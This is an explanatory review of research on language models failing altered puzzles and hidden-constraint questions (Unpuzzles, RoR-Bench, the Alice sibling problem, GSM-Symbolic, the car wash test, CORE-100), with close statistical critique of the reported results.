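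Other experiments give mixed results on how much harm memorisation does. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that small models trained on sums, some with wrong answers, memorised the wrong answers but kept a working method for addition. In *Memory Dial* (2026), accuracy on new questions stayed about the same when training encouraged memorisation, and tests with altered questions were inconclusive. But *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models which had memorised too much during further training lost accuracy when a harmless sentence, such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together", followed a maths problem. Memorisation is probably a poor measure of data quality by itself, because its effect depends on what else the model learns from the same examples.

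### When every example is correct

Data quality filters usually check for errors, repetition and poor writing. A training set can pass all of these checks and still lack the cases a model needs.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small GPT model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training data were a program's solutions to a million random starting boards. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. It could not have done this by memorising boards, because there are more than ten trillion possible ones.

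The model then failed on a board that was one move from being solved. Given a solved board, it started moving tiles and soon attempted an impossible move. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

The cause was that Bhatia chose the boards at random. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million will probably contain none. All the training solutions were correct, and the boards were highly varied by most measures. But nearly all the boards were well scrambled, so the model had almost no examples from which to learn that a game can start close to the solution.

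The training data did not cover this kind of board, so the model kept making moves that suit ordinary boards, which resembles a shortcut error. This result does not show how often chatbots fail in this way, because they learn from far more varied text.

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find examples that are correct but teach a shortcut. Suppose a model must learn whether two numbers add up to at least 10. The example "7 + 6: yes" is correct, so a filter that looks for mistakes will keep it, but the example also fits the rule "say yes if the first number is at least 5".

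Their method, SART, instead examines how each example would change the model. An example's gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction and strength of its effect on every parameter. SART calculates two quantities from it:

- *A* measures how closely the gradient points in the same direction as the average gradient of a separate set of trusted examples. It ranges from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).
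- *R* is the share of the gradient's strength that comes from the final answer and not from the reasoning before it.

With the settings that Cao and colleagues used, an example's shortcut score is

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5),

and its weight in training is e⁻³ˢ. An example with *A* = −0.1 and *R* = 0.7 has a score of 0.6, so it counts for about 17% as much as an example with a score of zero. SART also edits the gradients of suspicious examples, halving the part that comes from the final answer and removing the part that lies along the trusted direction. When an example points against the trusted direction, this removes a harmful effect. But when *A* is between 0 and 0.3, the published formula removes a helpful one.

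Cao and colleagues tested SART on three artificial tasks, including the addition task above. On questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, average accuracy was 19.4% with ordinary training and 87.9% with SART. Of the other methods, the one with the highest overall accuracy removes examples that seem harmful, and it reached 47.7% on these questions.

The size of this gain is uncertain. A separate table comparing different settings gives 74.2% for what appear to be the same ones. The model had only 3.2 million parameters, and the training sets had 2,000 examples each. SART was also no better than a simpler filter at detecting shortcut examples, so its advantage must come from how it handles them.

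A bigger problem is that SART needs trusted examples. The 500 it used all followed the true rule, so someone already had to know the rule and produce examples of it. Cao and colleagues compared SART with eleven other methods, but none of them simply added the 500 examples to the training set.

The tests also may not match SART's premise that correct examples can teach a shortcut. Cao and colleagues write that 70% of their training examples follow the shortcut rule and 30% follow the true rule. This wording suggests that the shortcut rule supplied the answers for that 70%. If so, some examples were wrong, such as "6 + 1: yes", and SART was correcting errors in the data as well as reducing the influence of correct examples. The premise is still plausible, since the MNLI sentence pairs that taught BERT to rely on word overlap were mostly correct, but these experiments do not show that SART would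 work on such data.

### How thin is the evidence on pre-training data?

Most experiments on coverage either change the data used in later training or train a very small model from scratch. To find out how pre-training data affect shortcut errors in chatbots, researchers would need to train several models of the same size on different text and test them on matched pairs of questions. This is expensive, and the closest experiments do not measure this effect.

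*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) keeps a model at 150 million parameters and varies the share of worked maths solutions in its training text from 0% to 100%. The model's prediction error on maths problems was lowest when solutions made up 20% of the text, and adding solutions later in training did not help. A model with lower prediction error usually gives better answers, but it can also lower its error by learning a shortcut. The Hubble models allow a similar comparison for test questions leaked into the training text, and phi-1.5 for synthetic text, but neither comparison measures how often a model follows a misleading cue.

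Recent models still respond to some surface cues despite cleaner training data. In MNLI, words such as "not" and "never" in the second sentence strongly suggest that it does not follow from the first. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports that when the researchers deleted these and other short function words, three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the questions that are easiest to guess from the second sentence alone. The researchers saw signs of such cues mainly in models with public parameters, and found no reliable effect in Grok 4.7. Developers do not publish enough about their training data to show whether it explains this difference.

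### How to tell a general repair from a patch

When a model's failure on a simple question becomes well known, the developer can add the question to the next model's training data, on purpose or by collecting web pages that discuss it. The new model may then answer that question correctly and still fail similar ones. Alexander's re-test of Marcus's prompts could not rule this out, because nobody outside OpenAI could check the newer model's training data.

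Outsiders can still test for a patch by rewording the question or changing its names and numbers, as GSM-Symbolic does for school maths. This shows whether the model depends on the exact text. Asking the original puzzle again is just as important, since a model trained on many simplified river puzzles might start answering "one crossing" to the real one, which would replace one shortcut with another. Xie and colleagues' altered puzzles test for both problems, because the answer changes while the required logic stays the same.

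A stronger test would include unpublished questions. Suppose researchers write 100 puzzles of the same kind, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. An older model gets 20% of each half right. If a newer model gets 90% of the published puzzles and 85% of the secret ones right, the improvement is mostly general. If it gets 90% and 30%, most of the improvement is specific to the published puzzles. Dividing the puzzles at random avoids the selection problem in Alexander's re-test, which used only known failures.

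Secret test questions do not stay useful forever. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k to keep models from being trained on it, but planned to release it by June 2025. To test commercial models, they also had to send the problems to companies and trust them not to use the problems for training.

Even a general repair may work on only one kind of puzzle. A model that has learned to check the size of the boat may still assume that knights tell the truth. The HANS results are a reason to test a patched model on related shortcuts that the new training data did not target. But a large and varied collection of patches could eventually teach a model to check the facts in general, as Gwern's argument about varied data predicts. If so, each new model should do better even on kinds of puzzle that no one had publicised before its training ended.

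## Do large models still recite answers when a familiar problem is changed?

Large models still do this, but newer ones do it less often. In the 2026 riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, recent models still did much worse on altered riddles than on the originals. Other tests, which use famous puzzles and school problems, give more detail about which changes cause errors. The newest models in those tests date from the first half of 2025, so the scores show how the error has developed but can't be used to judge how common it is at the end of 2026.

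### Famous puzzles made trivial

In their Unpuzzles dataset, Malek and colleagues pair 97 puzzles that are easy to find online with versions they edited slightly to make the answer obvious. In one original, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third opens every third one if it is closed and closes it if it is open, and so on, which leaves 10 lockers open. In the edited version, only the first two people walk past, so 50 stay open. A Gemini model answered 10 for both versions.

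In another puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? No, because each meeting removes one chameleon from two of the colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. If every chameleon ended up maroon, the difference between purple and yellow would be zero, since there would be none of either. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and steps of three can't turn any of them into zero.

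The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon.

OpenAI's o1 answered "yes" to this version, but it used the method for the original. It defined a quantity based on remainders after division by three, showed that meetings never change it, and used it to rule out all-purple and all-yellow endings. It then concluded that an all-maroon ending was possible because nothing had ruled it out. That does not follow, because a fixed quantity can only prove that an outcome is impossible. Gemini 1.5 Pro started with similar remainders and got the wrong answer.

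The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, so o1's flawed solution counts as a success.

| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
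| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |

Each gap is the difference between the two scores. The paper's text gives smaller gaps for Gemini 1.5 Pro (54) and o3 (9.1), but these figures do not match its table.

Every model did worse on the trivial versions than on the harder originals, and the gap was smallest for o3, the most recent OpenAI model in the study. To check for recitation, four annotators read the solutions of eight models and noted any that wrongly carried over assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 trivial versions wrong. Thirty of those wrong solutions contained material from the original puzzle, and 20 were almost identical to its solution. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 80 wrong, with 73 containing original material and 40 almost identical to the original solution.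 The newer model made fewer than half as many errors, but most still showed signs of recitation. That share is high partly because the puzzle writers looked for edits that made large models repeat the original answer.

In one case, o1 recited the answer to a well-known psychology question even though the question had been changed. In the original, Linda is a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and the reader must choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The right answer is "bank teller", because everyone in the second group is also in the first. In the edited version, the reader is told that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and must choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 explained the fallacy behind the original question, listed the original answer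 options and wrongly chose "bank teller".

### What the reworded puzzles add

Malek and colleagues also tested 64 of the trivial puzzles in new settings, such as the one with football fans instead of chameleons. A better score in the new setting suggests that the familiar wording had misled the model.

| Model | Original | Trivial | Trivial and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
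| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Rewording helped every model, although some of the gain comes from how the researchers selected the reworded puzzles. Most models still did worse on the reworded trivial puzzles than on the much harder originals. This suggests that memory raised their scores on the originals, or that some of the reworded puzzles were unclear.

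On these 64 puzzles, o3's scores on the originals and the trivial versions differ by only about one puzzle. o3 solved 85 of the 97 originals in the full set and about 47 of the 64 here, which would leave about 38 correct answers among the other 33 puzzles. The two tables must therefore come from different runs or different marking, so o3's gap on the full set can't be attributed to those 33 puzzles. It is unclear which table describes o3 better.

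### School problems with one changed condition

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for the same error with simpler problems. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, includes 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese. Seventeen people collected brain-teasers and children's reasoning problems from the internet, then changed a condition in each, not just the numbers, so that it needed a completely different solution. Other people checked each pair for errors and ambiguity.

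In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The two Chinese texts differ by a single character. Yan and colleagues report that o1 also failed their English translation, but that is weaker evidence because the translation has the cars travelling "in the opposite directions", which is also true of cars approaching each other.

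They gave the problems to 23 models, five times each. The table shows the average percentage correct for some of them. The last two columns give scores for runs where a notice before the problem told the model to take the wording literally.

| Model | Original | Altered | Original with notice | Altered with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
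| o3-mini (high) | 86.0 | 24.9 | 87.1 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 72.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.2 | 18.9 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3 | 13.2 | 36.2 | 13.5 |

Without the notice, scores fell by an average of 52 points. Comparing the two Qwen2.5 models gives a rough idea of the effect of size, because they belong to the same family. The larger model scored 31 points higher on the original problems but only 6 points higher on the altered ones, so size helped mainly where the familiar solution was correct. Some of this difference arose because Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models could already solve.

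Thirty-two of the altered text problems have no solution. One asks which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows, and another asks how to find an odd ball with an inaccurate balance. o1 recognised that these problems had no solution in 14% of its attempts, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 3%. Most of the drop would remain without these problems, because o1 would still have scored only about 34% on the remaining altered problems, and DeepSeek-R1 about 28%.

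A bigger uncertainty is the marking, because GPT-4o judged every answer and may not judge unusual ones reliably. Malek and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a judge of their trivial puzzles, and their error rates imply that it rejected 11 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 17 correct answers. Their procedure also required the reasoning to match a reference solution, so that rejection rate does not apply to RoR-Bench. But if GPT-4o also rejected correct answers there, the models' true scores on the altered problems would be higher than reported.

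### Could the models be correcting a typing error?

Someone who asks when two cars driving apart will meet has probably made a mistake, so it may be most helpful to answer the usual question, in which the cars drive toward each other. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the cars, and 9,990 of them mean the usual question. If 1% of those 9,990 write the wrong word, about 100 people will ask the altered question by accident and only 10 will ask it on purpose. A model that gives all 110 the usual answer will give about 91% of them the answer they wanted.

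Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by using the notice to tell the models that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow its literal wording. If the models had been failing mainly because they assumed a typing error, the notice should have brought their scores close to those on the original problems. But it raised the average score on altered problems by only about 5 points. The gain was about 11 points for o1 and GPT-4.5, so assuming an error may explain some of their failures, but most of those failures remained.

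The notice is an imperfect test, because a guarantee that a problem is correct could also suggest that it has a solution. That should have lowered scores on the 32 problems without one, yet o1's score on those rose from 14% to 27%. However, the notice lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by refusing to say whether a game was fair because the problem had not defined fairness.

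Stronger hints helped more. When the prompt included the original problem and its solution as well as the notice, o1 got 49% of the altered problems right. When the prompt instead included five other altered problems with their solutions, o1 got 44%, which was still about 40 points below its result on the original problems.

Many of the edits in Unpuzzles also do not look accidental. One adds a sentence about Linda's feminism, and another leaves out 98 of the people walking past the lockers. o1 used the new number of chameleons in its calculation, so it had not replaced the changed question with the original. In a trivial river-crossing puzzle, a model showed some awareness that the problem was different but then made up a reason for repeating the usual solution.

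The objection is stronger for some other questions. A few problems in RoR-Bench give the price of pears and ask for the price of apples, and Yan and colleagues limited their number because readers could mistake them for typing errors. The best answer to questions like these would point out the discrepancy. A model asked about the cars could reply that they will never meet as described, but would meet after 2.3 hours if they were driving towards each other. If it answers the usual question without mentioning the change, a user who meant what they wrote may not realise that it has answered a different question.

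### The sibling problem

Some tests avoid the objection by changing details that should not affect a problem's difficulty. In one example, Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) used this problem in *Alice in Wonderland* to argue that leading models show a "complete reasoning breakdown". The journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), has a more cautious title and adds results for reasoning models. A wrong answer to the problem can be a shortcut error, since the most common one repeats the number of sisters in the question. It is not recitation in the strict sense, because the problem is not an altered version of a famous one.

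The researchers wrote four versions of the problem with different numbers and gave each to every model at least 30 times. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. GPT-4o averaged 59% over the four versions, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models did much worse, and many never answered correctly. The numbers may not be the only cause of the variation, since two versions mention the brothers first and two mention the sisters first, and GPT-4's best and worst versions differ in this way.

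Nezhurina and colleagues asked other questions about the same family to check that the models could handle the individual steps. Models did well when asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, but this is weak evidence of understanding because repeating the number of brothers in the question gives the right answer. They also did well when asked how many girls there are in total, which is a better check. A model has to count Alice along with her sisters, so the answer is one more than the number of sisters, as in the original problem. The models could therefore do the arithmetic and work out that Alice was a girl, but they did not reliably count her when the question was about her brother.

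Larger models did better in both families tested, Llama 3.1 (8 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion to 72 billion). The smallest models were wrong almost every time. The largest were right more often, but their accuracy varied greatly from one version of the problem to the next.

Newer training did not always help. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both have versions with 70 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the school maths test, the Llama 3 version scored 93% and the Llama 2 version 57%. But on the sibling problem, Llama 3 averaged 5%, compared with 30% for Llama 2.

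### Did the sibling problem leak into training?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about a month after the sibling problem became public, solved it almost every time. It also succeeded when the researchers replaced Alice with Bob. But it did badly on a similar problem in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, and Bob has six brothers. The question is how many brothers Alice has, and the answer is seven because Bob is also her brother.

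Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem had entered Claude's training data. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most of the original versions. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but still failed the problem with both siblings. Leaked examples can therefore produce this kind of narrow improvement, but the experiment does not show that this happened to Claude, and a month leaves little time for a newly published problem to get into a model's training.

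The researchers therefore tested reasoning models on less well-known problems. In one, Alice has three male and six female friends, everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else, and nobody has any other friends. How many female friends does a male friend of Alice have? The answer is again seven. The table compares average accuracy on six versions of this problem with scores on MATH-500, a test of advanced school maths. The "distilled" models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by R1.

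| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 92.8% | 10.7% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The larger distilled Llama did much better than the smaller one, but the larger distilled Qwen did worse than the smaller one and got almost every answer wrong. Its size does not explain this, because s1.1, the model at the top of the table, also has 32 billion parameters and also started from a Qwen model. s1.1 was trained on only about 1,000 examples of reasoning, whereas DeepSeek used about 800,000 for its distilled models. The comparison does not establish what made the difference, but two models of the same size and similar origin scored 0% and 70% on the same easy problem after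 different training.

OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were the most consistent on the friends problem. But on a longer problem about two groups of colleagues, o3-mini was right more than 90% of the time on one version and less than 10% on another that differed by only one number. o3-mini dates from January 2025, so these results do not show whether the strongest models of 2026 still fail. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse, so a single weakness could make a model do badly on all of them.

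### New numbers in old maths problems

*GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), is the best-known test of this kind but has the weakest evidence for its main claim. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. This gave them 50 sets of 100 questions that needed the same steps as the originals. They then tested 25 models and compared each model's scores on the new sets with its score on the original 100 questions.

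Accuracy on the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and most models did better on the original questions than on the new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions had leaked into the training data and that the models were imitating familiar reasoning steps instead of reasoning logically.

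In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an article in ICLR Blogposts, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) use the paper as a case study in the need for better statistics. A short calculation shows why the variation between sets is weak evidence. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. Its score on a set of 100 questions will then have a standard deviation of

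√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points.

With 50 such sets, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 18 points through chance alone. Real questions vary in difficulty, which reduces the spread. But even if the model always solved half of the questions and had a 60% chance on each of the others, the typical difference would be about 16 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found differences no larger than this.

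The drop from the original questions to the new ones is harder to dismiss, because 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than they typically did on the new sets. If each model independently had an even chance of doing better on either, 21 or more would do better on the originals about once in 2,200 times. But the models' results are not independent, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would do better on them without having memorised anything.

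The new versions could be harder because they contain larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue against this, saying that they kept the numbers close to the original range and that models still calculate accurately within it. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) checks more directly by testing whether each model's drop in accuracy is statistically significant, trying four other prompt formats, and estimating the effect of larger numbers separately from that of using a new version. Only a drop that remained after these checks would be good evidence that a model had memorised the questions.

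Even without these corrections, the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Nezhurina and colleagues note this too when comparing the test with their own, but add that leaked GSM8K questions could have hidden a weakness. Some 2024 models therefore left hardly any room for later models to improve on this test.

### The smaller kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues also created GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant statement to each problem and caused much larger drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

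This is a clearer case of a shortcut than the changed numbers. School maths problems rarely include an irrelevant number, so using every number usually works. A person could also assume the small kiwis were mentioned for a reason, just as they might assume an odd question contains a typo. But the question is how many kiwis Oliver has, and that includes the small ones.

With the irrelevant statement added, accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, and o1-preview also did significantly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues then put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant statement, before the question, so a model could have copied the method and changed only the numbers. Some models still did no better, while others improved a great deal, including some that were weaker on ordinary GSM8K problems. The researchers take the failures as a sign of deeper problems in reasoning,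 but the improvements suggest that at least some models could ignore the extra statement once they had seen how to solve the problem.

People still often cite the 2024 results to describe current models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, set out to re-test the claims on frontier models from 2026 because its author had seen no follow-up showing that the weaknesses had gone. Any such re-test has to deal with leakage, because the GSM-Symbolic templates have been public since the original study and the kiwi problem is now famous.

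## Why do large models advise walking to the car wash?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all said to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

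Advising walking is a shortcut error but probably not recitation, since the question is not an altered version of a famous puzzle. The cue is the short distance, which usually makes walking the better choice. The altered riddles and school problems included the fact that changed the answer, but here the reader has to infer that the car needs to be at the car wash.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

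In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models, which had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven chose "drive". When he asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Thirty-three were never right. He published the results four days after the Mastodon post, almost certainly too soon for developers to have trained these models on it.

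Accuracy did not rise steadily with size or from one generation to the next. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older model from Google's cheapest tier, was right ten times out of ten, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. GPT-5 was right seven times, but its smaller versions, mini and nano, and the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, were each right once.

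A single right answer was weak evidence of sound reasoning. On the first attempt, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten repeats, it gave the same reason but answered "walk".

Wunderlich also had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% said to drive. He concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as an average person. But each person answered only once, so the 71.5% is the share of people who answered correctly, while GPT-5's score is how often one model did. Many of those people might have said "drive" every time. Some of the others probably followed the same shortcut or understood the question differently, because careless clicking alone would explain the wrong answers only if 57% of the participants chose at random.

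### Does the question leave too much out?

Commenters on Hacker News (2026), a technology forum, objected that the question omits the car's location. If the car is already at the car wash, walking is sensible. One commenter suggested adding that the car is with the person asking.

The models' explanations do not support the reading that the car was already at the car wash. Wunderlich found that the wrong answers cited the short distance, fuel savings and the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

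Jo tested the objection more directly, using a distance of 100 metres. Without extra information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 trials. When the prompt said that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20. The missing location may explain some of the errors, but most remained after Jo supplied it.

### What changes when the car wash is farther away

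Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, call an unstated requirement like this one a hidden constraint. They tested whether the constraint controls a model's answer or is only one influence on it. They used seven models with public parameters, so they could calculate the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" instead of collecting sample answers. Their score is the log-odds of walking:

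s = log P(walk) − log P(drive).

A positive score means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At a score of 2.2, for example, "walk" is about nine times as probable.

The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in questions about washing a car and getting coffee. For coffee, the sensible answer changes from walking to driving as the distance grows. For the car wash, driving is right at every distance, so a model that followed the constraint would always score below zero.

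| Model | Car wash at 100 m | Car wash at 10 m | Coffee at 10 m | Shortest distance at which the model chose to drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | +13.8 | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km |
| Qwen3 8B | +4.7 | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m |
| Qwen3 14B | +12.0 | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m |
| Qwen3 32B | +5.9 | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +2.2 | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km |
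| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m |

At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. The distance at which they switched to driving ranged from 200 metres to 3 kilometres, although the car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance. In every model, the car wash scores fell with distance much as the coffee scores did, but from a lower starting point. Li and colleagues conclude that needing the car at the destination lowers the scores but doesn't stop them from depending on distance.

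The mistake is that the six curves start above zero. It is reasonable that they fall with distance, since a longer distance is one more reason to drive.

Among the four Qwen3 models, the preference for walking fell from 4 to 8 billion parameters, rose at 14 billion and fell again at 32 billion. The difference between the coffee and car wash scores roughly measures the constraint's influence. At 10 metres, the constraint cancelled 52%, 64%, 34% and 42% of the preference for walking, in order from the smallest model to the largest. On the distractor-task account, this share should eventually pass 100% as models grow, but it did not rise steadily across these four sizes.

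GPT-OSS-120B chose to drive in all six wordings, while the smaller GPT-OSS model was always wrong. But the constraint affected them about equally, lowering the score, averaged over all distances, by 2.5 in the larger model and 2.0 in the smaller one. The larger model was right because it hardly favoured walking, even for coffee 10 metres away. If its score for coffee had been 8.4, like Qwen3 32B's, a drop of 2.5 would have left it at 5.9, and it would still have firmly favoured walking to the car wash.

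Its success also depended on how the researchers asked. In Wunderlich's test, the same model answered "drive" only once in ten tries. The two tests used different distances and answer formats, but a model that based its answer on the constraint should have passed both.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with a petrol station and a tyre shop. Across all three settings, the six failing models got 9 of 108 questions right. Six of those nine were about the tyre shop. That setting is a poor test because the car has a flat tyre, and driving on it could do damage. All these scores come from models that had to answer without test-time reasoning.

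### Right answers that come from caution

A model can also say "drive" because it treats driving as the safe answer, whether or not the car is needed. To detect this, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 matched pairs of questions. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the best choice, because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp is not. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version. This agreement largely answers the complaint that such questions are ambiguous.

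Let *p*_A be the probability that a model chooses the option the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and *p*_R the probability that it chooses the same option when the constraint has been removed. **Selectivity** is the difference between them, and **balanced accuracy** converts it to a scale on which ignoring the constraint scores 0.5:

S = *p*_A − *p*_R

balanced accuracy = (1 + S) / 2

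Claude Opus 4.6 had a *p*_A of 1.00 and a *p*_R of 0.18. Its selectivity was therefore 0.82 and its balanced accuracy 0.91. A model that always says "drive" has a *p*_A and a *p*_R of 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy 0.5, although it would score 100% on a test made up only of questions about washing the car.

The table shows six of the ten models. The last column gives *p*_A for the 16 pairs in which an object has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash.

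| Model | *p*_A | *p*_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | *p*_A when an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.28 |
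| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | not given |

All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The raters' score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on *p*_A but fourth on selectivity.

Selectivity counts both kinds of mistake equally, which may not match what users care about. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but someone who walks to the car wash to wash their car has to go back for it.

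### Why are presence questions the hardest?

Only 16 of the 100 pairs in CORE-100 concern an object's presence, but they account for about 70% of the missed constraints. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, models on average gave the correct answer, to drive, only 46% of the time. They rarely missed other kinds of constraint, such as a shop that does not offer the service or a time limit that has passed.

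Large models may advise walking because people often write about opening hours and what shops sell, but seldom write that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Text about short trips also usually treats a car as a way to move people, while in this question the car itself has to be moved. Li and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Their broader but less controlled benchmark, HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark), shows the same weakness. Fourteen models averaged 61.5% on presence questions and between 82% and 93% on the other four kinds. HOB includes two pairs of models that differ mainly in size:

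| Model | All questions with a hidden constraint | Presence questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 77.7% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.3% | 54.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.6% | 31.7% |

The larger model did better on presence questions in one family and worse in the other. This evidence is limited because each family had only two sizes, but like the distance test, it shows no consistent benefit from size.

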